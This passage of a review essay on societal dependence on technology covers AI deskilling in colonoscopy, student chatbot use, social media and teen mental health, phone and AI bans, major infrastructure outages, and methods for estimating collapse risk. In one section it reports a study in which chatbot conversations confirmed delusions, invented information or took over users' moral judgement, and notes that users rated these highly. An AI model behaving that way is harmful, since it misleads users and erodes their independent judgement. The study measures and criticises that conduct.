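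In observational studies, researchers do not control the other causes of a change. If doctors find fewer tumours after their hospital buys an AI system, their patients or workload may also have changed. Researchers can subtract the change among people who did not get the technology, as in the trials of AI help. Without random assignment, the result is correct only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which nobody can observe. This assumption is easier to believe in a natural experiment, where a law or an accident of timing determines who gets the technology.

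### Doctors who had worked with AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of the doctor's performance is the detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. In late 2021 four Polish clinics installed an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. For a trial, they switched it on for some days and off for others.

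*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the AI system arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent, with a margin of error for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The 19 doctors averaged more than 27 years' experience. The rate fell at all four clinics, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Much argument rests on this result, because *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

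Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which complicates the comparison between the two periods. The clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who saw several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone.

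In randomised trials, AI systems of this kind have raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points. Yet with the system on, the Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, slightly fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. Something that lowered detection in every examination, such as a change in the patients, could have produced this result. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials exaggerated the benefit of AI, because doctors in the control groups had used AI on other days and had become worse without it. Both explanations could be true. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

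Even if AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. A doctor with decades of practice is unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues assume that doctors who get used to prompts become less motivated and less focused without them. That would be a loss of attention, which people might recover faster than a lost skill. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation", because doctors may pay more attention to the parts of the job that the tool does not do. They want hospitals to schedule regular work with the AI off and to track performance with and without it separately. In reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as "hypothesis-generating".

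A Norwegian trial has since tested the effect of removing the AI altogether. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

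| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error ran from a 24 percent fall to a 12 percent rise in the odds of finding a polyp. The Polish estimate was a 31 percent fall in the odds of finding an adenoma, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely in Norway.

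Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and suggest that the effect may fade once the tool is gone. If so, a long outage would be less dangerous than the argument about dependence implies, because doctors would perform worst at the start and then improve. But the experienced Norwegians got no measurable help from the AI, so perhaps they never came to rely on it.

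### Eleven quarters of mathematics homework

ChatGPT became available to almost all students at once in late 2022, so there was no group without access to compare them with. Rismanchian and colleagues therefore compared types of problems rather than groups of students, using data from McGraw Hill's online mathematics platform, ALEKS. A student can copy an ALEKS word problem into a chatbot and paste back the answer within seconds. Graph problems, which require the student to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen, were much harder to hand over to a chatbot.

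The researchers used 3.2 million records from 2015 to 2025 to calculate how the time students spent on word problems changed relative to graph problems. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, this relative time fell by 31 percent in high-school courses, 27 percent in college courses and 9 percent in middle-school courses. It did not detectably change in Grade 5, where children are about ten.

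To check whether students were spending less time because they studied more efficiently, the researchers used a placement test that some students take under supervision and others take alone. Among students who took it alone, the time spent on word problems fell by 12 percent relative to graph problems. It did not fall among supervised students, so students had not become faster at doing the work themselves.

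The test also includes a few questions the software picks at random. Under supervision, the odds of a right answer on word problems fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems, which would lower a student's chance of getting one right from 60 percent to about 53 percent. Without supervision, the odds rose by 85 percent, which would raise the same student's chance from 60 percent to about 74 percent.

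Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use predicts this reversal. However, the rise in unsupervised scores and the fall in supervised scores could have separate causes. The rise is good evidence that students use AI during tests, but it does not explain why supervised scores fell. Weaker reading, for instance, would hurt students more on word problems than on graphs, and the test records begin in mid-2020, when the pandemic had disrupted schools. The supervised result is also imprecise. It rests on 6,698 answers, and the margin of error runs from a 2 percent fall in the odds to a 44 percent fall.

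The researchers did not observe AI use directly, and could not link the students who studied less to those who did worse on the test. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, and the fifth has been an intern there. Still, the result agrees with that of the Turkish school trial of GPT-4, and it covers nearly three years of ordinary study. The method may not work for much longer, because newer AI systems can read graphs and operate a browser.

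### Judgement in 1.5 million conversations

Homework logs can show whether people still practise a skill, but not whether they still make up their own minds. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for evidence on the second question in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

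The study defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. In one example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might wrongly tell her that the forest is scrubland, talk her out of caring about it, or draft a public comment that she submits without noticing that it misstates her view. Losing a skill does not by itself count as disempowerment, so the study measures something different from dependence. Under its definition, a sailor who forgets how to steer by the stars but has satellite navigation is no less empowered.

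A transcript seldom shows what someone really values, so the researchers rated each conversation's potential to disempower the user, on a scale from none to severe.

| What the conversation could distort | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI endorses a questionable belief | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information |
| Value judgements | The user regularly lets the AI decide what is right | The user systematically hands over moral judgement |
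| Actions | The user regularly delegates significant but isolated decisions | The user delegates many decisions in several areas of life |

One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest. Of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, 0.076 percent (about one in 1,300) had severe potential to distort beliefs. Severe potential to distort values or actions was rarer, but each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. Some users came to believe in elaborate conspiracies against them. Others sent a partner or relative a message the AI had written and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

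Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. This estimate is sensitive to small errors. If the rating model mislabelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about two-thirds of the severe cases would be mistakes. In a check against human ratings, more than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings, so the model could still have confused moderate cases with severe ones. The estimate could also be too low, because the filter discarded about a tenth of the relevant conversations and people who regret following advice may never go back and tell the chatbot.

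The study has no comparison with life without chatbots, where friends, horoscopes and internet forums also confirm people's suspicions and tell them to leave their partners. A daily total also doesn't show the effect on a society. If 76,000 conversations a day push people in unrelated directions, the damage falls mainly on them and those close to them. Public institutions would be in more danger if one widely used model gave millions of people the same mistaken view, a common-mode failure that the study did not test for. It found the problem concentrated in private life, with moderate or severe potential in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1 percent of those about software.

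Two other findings suggest that the problem may not correct itself. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential, so a company that trains its model on such ratings could make the problem worse. The share of rated conversations with this potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, though the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed.

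### The dispute over adolescents

Smartphones spread among teenagers in the early 2010s, and American teenagers' mental health worsened at about the same time. In government surveys, the share of American high-school students who reported persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 28 percent in 2011 to 42 percent in 2021. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that phones and social media are the main cause.

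Some of the best evidence for harm comes from before smartphones. Facebook opened to American colleges in stages from 2004, so the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin could compare students who had access with students at colleges that did not yet have it. They found that Facebook's arrival worsened mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. But these students were older than the teenagers the dispute is about, and Facebook in 2004 was very different from TikTok.

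In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, likewise note that reviews have found only small associations. According to *Debate*, a journal article on Australia's social media ban, most studies collect data at a single point in time, so they cannot show whether social media makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers use it more. Lim, Cheng and Lim (2026), in *Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media*, write that the risk seems to depend more on the teenager and the content than on hours of use.

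Part of the disagreement is about what to average. In 2022, Jean Twenge, Haidt and colleagues reanalysed much of the same survey data, separating social media from other screens and girls from boys. They found a considerably stronger link between social media use and poor mental health among girls.

The other part is about what such comparisons can detect. If use accounts for 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being, the correlation is about 0.06 (the square root of 0.004). A teenager whose use is one standard deviation above average would then score about 0.06 standard deviations below average on well-being. A rise in sadness from 28 to 42 percent equals a shift of nearly 0.4 standard deviations in the whole population. For use to explain the whole rise, its average would need to have increased by about six standard deviations, which is hardly possible.

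Haidt can accept this arithmetic because he thinks much of the harm falls on users and nonusers alike. If teenagers stop meeting in person, a teenager without a phone is lonely too, and comparing heavy users with light users misses that harm. The students who did not use TikTok but would have paid to have it shut down across their campus make this more credible. But within one country, harm that falls equally on users and nonusers can't be separated from the effects of anything else that changed in those years, so the surveys can neither confirm nor refute it.

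*Delaying children’s first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) reports research suggesting that parents, schools and the age of first use may matter as much as restrictions on access. Parents who delay a child's first account probably differ from other parents in many ways, and any of those differences could protect the child, which weakens comparisons between children who started early and those who started late.

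### The dispute over democracy

In 2023, Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues reviewed nearly 500 studies of digital media and democracy. They found that digital media use was mostly associated with more political participation and knowledge, especially in autocracies and newer democracies. In established democracies, it tended to be associated with less trust, more hostility between parties and more support for populists. Most of the studies were correlational.

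The strongest causal evidence comes from the spread of fast mobile internet, which reached different regions in different years. Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya used these differences in timing to study 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. When fast mobile internet arrived, people's confidence in their government fell, at least where the internet was not censored. In Europe, ruling parties lost votes and populist opposition parties gained them. In Germany, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that when anti-refugee posts on Facebook increased, attacks on refugees rose more in towns where more people used the site. The link weakened during internet and Facebook outages.

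Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro provide the best evidence on the other side. In the United States, they found that political polarisation grew most among older people, who used the internet least. They also compared 12 rich countries over four decades and found that hostility between parties fell in half of them, although the internet spread in all 12. The internet therefore cannot be enough by itself to divide a country. It may still worsen divisions where other conditions are right, and older people may pick up hostility indirectly, from television and politicians who respond to social media.

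People also disagree about what counts as damage. Guriev and colleagues found that mobile internet helped people learn about real corruption. Someone who thinks a government needs public trust to act in a crisis may see the loss of confidence as damage, while someone who thinks voters should punish corrupt officials will see it as voters holding officials to account. More data on trust cannot settle this disagreement. To test the argument about distraction, researchers would need to know whether governments became slower to notice and solve problems, which measures of trust, votes and hostility do not show.

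### Bans on phones and AI in schools

A ban applies to a whole group at once, so studying one can reveal effects that spread between people. It can also show whether people can escape a collective trap together. School phone bans are the oldest example, and their measured effects are mostly small.

Louis-Philippe Beland and Richard Murphy studied 91 English schools that banned mobile phones at different times. After the bans, exam scores rose by about 0.06 standard deviations on average and by about 0.14 among the weakest pupils, with no change among the strongest. A Swedish study with a similar design found no effect. In Norway, Sara Abrahamsson found that bullying fell after bans, and that girls got better grades and made fewer visits to health services for psychological symptoms. David Figlio and Umut Özek studied a large Florida school district, where suspensions rose in the first year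 of a ban and test scores improved slightly in the second.

In 2025 Victoria Goodyear and colleagues compared strict and permissive phone rules across 30 English secondary schools and found no difference in pupils' well-being. Pupils at the strict schools used their phones about 40 minutes less during school hours, but not detectably less over the whole day. A school ban may therefore help pupils concentrate in lessons but do little about the trap of phone use, which operates mainly in the evening.

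The limits on AI are much newer. In September 2026 New York City announced a ban on student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week. Neither policy has measured results yet. New York's ban covers the ages at which Rismanchian and colleagues found little or no change in study time, but not high schools, where they found the largest fall. Researchers could still learn from it by comparing pupils just below and just above the cut-off. Both cities will struggle to control what students do at home, where much of the copying probably happens.

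### Australia's minimum age for social media

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required large platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Platforms that don't comply could be fined up to A$50 million, according to *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026). Children and parents face no penalty. Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban* reports that platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and another 300,000 by March.

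Surveys of children show a much smaller change. eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, questioned 803 children aged 10 to 15 and their parents just before the law took effect and again about three months later. The table gives the main results from *Early days, early insights* (2026).

| | Before the law | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
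| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who say most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who say those without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents who feel pressure to allow what other parents allow | 22.6% | 17.3% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Most children who kept an account did not have to trick the platform. Half said it had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18 percent said it had wrongly judged them old enough. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance update, notes that some platforms let children repeat the same age check until they passed.

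A separate study of 408 adolescents found that more than 85 percent of under-16s were still using restricted platforms after three months. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that daily use held steady among children aged 12 and 13, fell slightly at 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16, whom the law does not cover. Use at 14 and 15 might therefore also have risen without the law.

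Children's sleep, self-esteem, distress and well-being did not change in the regulator's survey. This is very weak evidence on whether social media is harmful, because so few children left. The share of children with accounts fell by about 10 points. If every child who lost an account gained 0.2 standard deviations in well-being, more than three times the gain from leaving Facebook in the American trials, the average would rise by only 0.02 standard deviations, which is too small for a survey of 803 children to detect. The survey also had no comparison group, and its two rounds took place in different seasons. Children reported more homework at the follow-up, for example, but the first round had run into the summer holidays.

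Fewer Australian children now think that those without social media miss out. One told the regulator, "I am not missing out as much", because more friends had left. This change could matter because students in the TikTok experiment needed less money to leave if they thought others were leaving too, so a trap of this kind should weaken when people merely expect others to go. But beliefs changed more than behaviour did, and eSafety suspects that publicity may explain much of the shift. It could reverse if children find that nearly everyone is still on social media. The share of parents who worried that their own child would be left out did not fall.

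The law may also have made children's use harder for parents to see. More parents were unaware of it than before, which could do harm if a child in trouble online becomes less willing to ask for help. About two-thirds of parents supported the law both before and after it took effect, so the difficulty so far has been enforcement, not a lack of support for stopping together.

Two planned studies should provide better evidence. The regulator plans to survey families for two years, and *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that will question young adolescents and measure their mental health and cognition in four waves. Both studies will be more informative if platforms start to enforce the age limit, because the change in children's lives would then be large enough to measure. Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye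 have moved towards similar laws. If these take effect on different dates, researchers could compare countries that have a ban with countries that do not yet have one, much as Braghieri and colleagues did with colleges that got Facebook at different times.

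## Reports of failures in widely shared systems

Studies of skills and attention measure how people change while a technology is working. A large outage takes the technology away from a whole population at once, which no trial of chatbots or smartphones has done. Companies and governments usually publish an account of what went wrong, but the people who write it may be trying to protect a reputation or defend against a lawsuit.

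Four recent episodes are documented well enough to compare. Each began with a fault, so each was an accident in the narrow sense, but ordinary deployment had exposed millions of people to that fault.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike is an American company whose Falcon program watches computers for signs of an attack. At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July 2024, it sent Windows computers a small file of new detection rules "as part of regular operations", according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The Hacker News (2024) traces the crashes that followed mainly to a mismatch between the 21 inputs the rules referred to and the 20 that Falcon supplied. The mismatch did no harm for months because earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st input. One of the new rules checked that input, so Falcon tried to read a value that did not exist. The Independent's *CrowdStrike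 reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown* explains that Falcon runs in the kernel, the innermost part of Windows. An error there stops the whole computer.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate, and many crashed again at each restart before they could download a correction. Technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Encrypted disks also needed a recovery key, and some organisations had stored their keys on servers that had crashed too. About 99 percent of the Windows machines running Falcon were online again by 29 July, ten days after the crashes, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

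TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that several errors had to combine to cause the outage. The damage was so widespread mainly because CrowdStrike sent the file to every customer at once. If it had started with 1 percent of customers, about 85,000 computers would have crashed.

During the CrowdStrike outage, hospitals cancelled appointments and went back to paper, and some airlines wrote boarding passes by hand. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they examined, a finding CrowdStrike disputed. Delta Air Lines fared worst of the airlines, cancelling about 7,000 flights over five days because its system for matching crews to flights fell too far behind for staff to catch up by telephone. Parametrix, an insurance analysis firm, estimated that the 500 largest American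 companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly. No official inquiry has attributed a death to the outage.

This was a common-mode failure because the same file disabled every machine in the same way. Delta's five days of disruption were a cascading failure that followed.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, called it the first European blackout caused by rising voltage. Half an hour earlier, operators had calmed two swings in the flow of power with measures that also raised the voltage. Power plants disconnect automatically when voltage gets too high, to protect their equipment. Some of the plants that disconnected had been helping to limit the voltage, so it rose further and more plants disconnected. Within about half a minute, the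 shortage of power had caused Spain's grid to lose synchronisation with the rest of Europe's, and the lines to France disconnected. The grid's emergency defence, which cuts off customers to reduce demand, probably made the voltage problem worse, because lightly loaded lines run at a higher voltage.

The Spanish government's inquiry blamed the grid operator for scheduling too few plants that could control voltage, and some of those plants for controlling it poorly. The operator and the power companies blamed each other. Solar and wind farms were supplying most of Spain's power, but under the rules of the time they ran at fixed settings that did not respond to the voltage.

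Hospitals switched to generators, shops took cash where they could, and rescuers helped about 35,000 people off stranded trains. Mobile phones were a less reliable fallback because many masts had only a few hours of battery power. Engineers restarted the grid using power from hydroelectric plants and the lines to France and Morocco. Portugal's network was back after about 12 hours and Spain's after about 16.

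The Spanish employers' federation estimated that the blackout cost €1.6 billion, or 0.1 percent of Spain's annual output. News organisations linked at least seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal to the blackout, including people poisoned by generator fumes. Such death counts are probably too low. After the blackout of August 2003, researchers comparing death records estimated about 90 extra deaths in New York City, far more than officials had counted.

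The blackout was a cascade, since each plant that disconnected from the grid caused others to disconnect. It was also partly a common-mode failure, because so many plants followed the same fixed settings.

### The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025

Amazon rents computing power to other companies from groups of data centres. The oldest and busiest group is in northern Virginia. Early on 20 October 2025, local time, one copy of a program that maintains the internet address of a database there fell behind another copy. The slower copy overwrote the current address list with an old one. The other copy then deleted the old list as obsolete, which left the database with no address. According to Amazon, the database was still working, but other systems could not find it.

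Engineers restored the address by hand in under three hours. Meanwhile, the system that starts new virtual servers lost track of the physical machines it manages. When it tried to register them all again, requests expired before it could finish them and went back into the queue, much like the complaints in the example of the overwhelmed government office. Engineers had to hold back new requests and restart parts of the system, and services took about 14 hours to recover fully.

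During the outage, banks, games, messaging apps and British government websites failed, and the monitoring site Downdetector received more than 17 million reports. Most of these services had no manual version. Companies that kept working copies of their systems in another region could switch to them, and bank customers could still use cash. Some owners of internet-connected beds could not change their mattress temperature until the manufacturer, Eight Sleep, added a way to control the bed without the cloud. Parametrix estimated the direct cost to American companies at $500 million to $650 million. News reports did not link any deaths to the outage.

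Within Amazon the failure was a cascade. For Amazon's customers it was a common-mode failure, because unrelated businesses stopped together.

### Seven outages in a week

In November 2026, seven large organisations had outages within a week. The table is based on *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press (AP) article.

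| Date | Organisation | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft (email and office software) | A failed server upgrade and a "latent defect" in an earlier network fix |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | A malfunction in its communications network |
| 16 November | United Airlines | A system outage, with no cause given |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
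| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | An unspecified technical issue |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | "Scheduled routine maintenance" |

The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a link between the outages or of a cyberattack. Somebody did break into an unclassified CIA system, in a separate incident. The outages could plausibly have been a coincidence. If on average two outages a week are big enough to make the news, and they happen independently, a calendar week with seven or more would occur in about one year in five. Reporters also notice smaller failures once they are looking for a pattern.

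Hurried patching may still have contributed to the disruptions. AI tools had recently found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and organisations were rushing to fix them. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said this patching had caused some systems, including the NSA's, to "not come back up". Grantham-Philips and colleagues also quote Senator Mark Warner, who saw good reason to think the disruptions were side effects of efforts to make systems safer. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI.

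If Clayton is right, the NSA's outage shows that protecting against faulty updates can conflict with protecting against attackers. The lesson of the CrowdStrike crash was to release updates slowly, so that a bad one reaches few machines. But attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it repairs, and Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that some now use AI to do so. While an organisation tests a patch, its unpatched machines remain open to these attackers. Even a competent organisation may have to choose between the two dangers, so the problem is partly structural.

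### The grounding of US flights

The FAA's failure was the most serious of the seven. American air traffic control relies on "one of the largest telecommunications systems in the country", according to an expert in AP's *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights* (2026). At about 3:30 p.m. on 13 November, a flood of data disrupted radar and radio links at 17 of the 22 centres that guide aircraft between airports, according to Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). There were about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds, far fewer than a modern server can handle but too many for the FAA's old equipment. The flood came from a radar site in Texas and a radio site in Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris was installing a new router, and it ended when L3Harris cut off both sites.

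The parties disagree about what went wrong. L3Harris said that two types of router were incompatible and that changing a circuit from copper to fibre had made the problem worse (Hanson, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, 2026). The manufacturer had said earlier in November that its router worked as the installer had configured it. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress on 1 December that the cause was a "bad installation" (ABC News, *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*, 2026). The next day, the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, called for closer supervision of contractors (AP, *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*, 2026).

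The FAA's fallback was to halt departures across the country "out of an abundance of caution", in the words of its *Nationwide Ground Stop*. Some radar and radio links still worked, so controllers could guide the roughly 3,500 aircraft already in the air, and all of them landed safely. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m., after nearly five hours. Operators cancelled 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the halt.

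The failure was a cascade, because the flood spread through the network from two sites. It was also a common-mode failure, because the centres' reliance on the same ageing equipment made the damage so great. The week's outages as a group were neither, unless investigators find a common cause.

Air travel can be stopped more safely than most systems. Grounded passengers are annoyed, but hospitals must keep treating patients and cities need a steady supply of food. The grounding therefore provides little evidence of how people would cope with losing a service they need every day.

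### What concentration contributed

Market shares can understate concentration. The 8.5 million computers that crashed in 2024 were less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft. The crashes did so much harm because organisations such as airlines, hospitals and banks tend to buy Falcon. Cloud computing is concentrated even by market share. In late 2025 Amazon had roughly 30 percent of the world market, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had more than 60 percent, according to Synergy Research Group. These figures leave out companies that rent from a supplier that rents from Amazon.

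The customers had good reasons for their choices. Suppose a thousand firms each run their own servers, which are down for 20 hours a year at random times. On average, two or three firms are down at any moment. All thousand then move to a cloud provider that is down for only five hours a year. Each firm gains 15 hours of service a year and sees only that improvement in its own records, but all thousand are now down during the same five hours.

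Concentration also helps in a crisis, because one repair can restore everyone. When Amazon's engineers fixed the address, they fixed it for thousands of companies that could not have employed such engineers themselves. CrowdStrike's customers did not get this benefit because each had to repair its own machines.

Customers of the same supplier can be affected very differently when it fails. American Airlines and Delta both used CrowdStrike, but American recovered days earlier. Southwest did not use it and flew almost normally, which kept part of the country's air service going. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, argues that company boards overlook reliability. Delta's experience supports this, but even a board that paid attention to reliability would count only its own company's losses.

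### Were the preconditions for collapse present?

Manheim's fragile world hypothesis depends on failures that spread or coincide, that are too rare for people to learn from, and that leave people unable to return to simpler methods. The failures in all four episodes spread or coincided.

Rarity fits these cases poorly, since there were four large failures in 28 months, and each led to changes. CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages. Spain changed its rules so that solar and wind farms can help control voltage. Amazon switched off the faulty automation worldwide, and the FAA disabled the function that had caused the flood on about 60 similar routers. These repairs mostly prevent the same faults from recurring, but Manheim worries about faults nobody has thought of. People also forget earlier failures. Bedford was surprised that installing a device in a remote location had such wide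 effects, according to the Altoona Mirror's *FAA leader explains air disruption to Congress* (2026). Yet in 2009 a technician at Harris, which later became part of L3Harris, misconfigured a router and delayed 820 flights.

Backups have shared a fault with the main system before. In *FAA Orders Ground Stop For All Flights Across The U.S*, Altman and Rogoway (2026) describe an earlier nationwide ground stop in January 2023, when the system that sends safety notices to pilots failed. Contractors had accidentally deleted files while synchronising the main database with its backup.

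The evidence is most mixed on whether people could return to older methods. Paper, cash, generators and radio all worked, at least for a few hours and with less capacity than the systems they replaced. Cloud services mostly had no fallback. Repairs were more worrying because they sometimes depended on the systems that had failed, as when recovery keys were stored on crashed servers.

| Episode | How it failed | Time to recover | Help from outside the failure |
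|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Common-mode, some cascades | Hours to ten days | Technicians with working computers |
| Iberian blackout | Mainly a cascade | 12 to 16 hours | Power from France and Morocco |
| Amazon | Both | About 14 hours | Other regions, working internet |
| US air traffic | Both | Nearly five hours | Radar and radio links that still worked |

In every case, something the failure had not reached helped to end it. Spain's engineers might have restarted the grid using only the country's hydroelectric plants, but it would probably have taken longer without power from France and Morocco. If the failure had spread to those countries too, the engineers would have had to try.

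### Resilience or a near miss

A hopeful interpretation of these episodes is that modern societies are resilient. The faults affected millions of people, but nearly everyone was back to normal within days. Spain lost a thousandth of a year's output, far below Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation. People improvised, neighbours helped, and engineers repaired systems that many of them had never had to restart.

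The other reading is that these events were near misses that ended well partly by luck. The Iberian blackout came at midday in mild spring weather. In a January freeze, homes without heating would have become dangerous within hours. The New York Times' *AI Will bring more tech outages, disruptions* (2026) compares software to a house of cards, which looks stable until it falls.

People find it hard to learn from near misses. The management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students and NASA staff to judge a manager whose spacecraft mission had narrowly escaped disaster by chance. Participants rated him almost as highly as a manager whose mission had simply succeeded, and well above one who had made the same decisions but been unlucky. Governments could similarly conclude that their precautions are adequate after a series of outages from which systems recovered.

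Four recoveries are very weak statistical evidence. If every such outage had a 50 percent chance of leading to collapse, four in a row would still end in recovery one time in 16. Many more large outages have ended in recovery, which rules out a chance that high. But if the chance were 3 percent per outage, a hundred in a row would still end in recovery about 5 percent of the time. The calculation also assumes that future shocks will resemble past ones, which people who see these outages as near misses deny.

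The two readings are partly compatible. Societies evidently recover well from outages that last hours or days and leave other regions intact, so a shock of that size probably won't cause collapse. But the record contains almost nothing about outages that last a month or leave nobody outside to help. Mathis (2026) reports in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* that the November cluster set off panic buying. This could matter in a longer crisis because panic buying can empty shops unaffected by any fault, although it also leaves some households better prepared for the next outage.

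### Data that could decide between them

Recovery times would show how quickly outages become less common as they get longer. Suppose a country has one outage of at least ten hours each year. If outages become half as frequent each time the minimum length doubles, one lasting at least about a week should happen every 16 years, and one lasting at least nearly a month every 64 years. If they become a quarter as frequent, the intervals are 256 and 4,096 years. Good records of a few dozen outages might be enough to tell which pattern a single kind of system follows. Researchers would also have to compare recovery times with how long supplies last. In a 16-hour power cut, a hospital with fuel for two days could keep running, but a phone mast with a four-hour battery would fail.

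The most useful measure of concentration would be the share of essential services whose main system and backup depend on the same supplier, region or piece of software. Financial supervisors in the European Union already collect some of this data. Since 2025, banks and insurers have had to keep a register of their technology suppliers, and in November of that year the supervisors named 19 suppliers, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, as critical to the financial system. Hospitals, food distributors and water companies would need similar registers. If the share proved small, or fell over time, a single fault would be less likely to disable both a service's main system and its backup.

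Lost fallbacks are the hardest to measure, because nobody knows whether an old method still works until someone tries it. In drills, a hospital could spend a day each year using paper records, and a supermarket chain could run a few shops without its ordering system, while observers recorded how much of the normal work got done. Stable results over a decade of growing dependence would support the hopeful reading. If a hospital could treat 60 percent of its usual patients using paper records one year and only 40 percent five years later, it would have become more fragile, even if every real outage in between had lasted less than an hour.

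## Expert judgement, scenarios and simulations

No outage has yet brought down a modern society, so researchers cannot estimate the chance of such a collapse by counting past cases. They have to rely on arguments, models or expert opinion. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 published estimates for existential hazards and compared ten methods that researchers have used or could use. The ratings in the table come from that paper, and the last column follows from how each method works.

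| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Use for a slow collapse with many causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical arguments about humanity's place in history | Very low | Very low | Gives a starting guess but no causes |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | Needs similar past events or a short chain of steps |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Needs one defined failure |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Good, if someone can supply the probabilities |
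| Adapting a large existing model | High | High | Good, if a suitable model exists |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | Possible, but hard to check |
| Averaged survey | Medium | Low | Possible, if the question describes the process |
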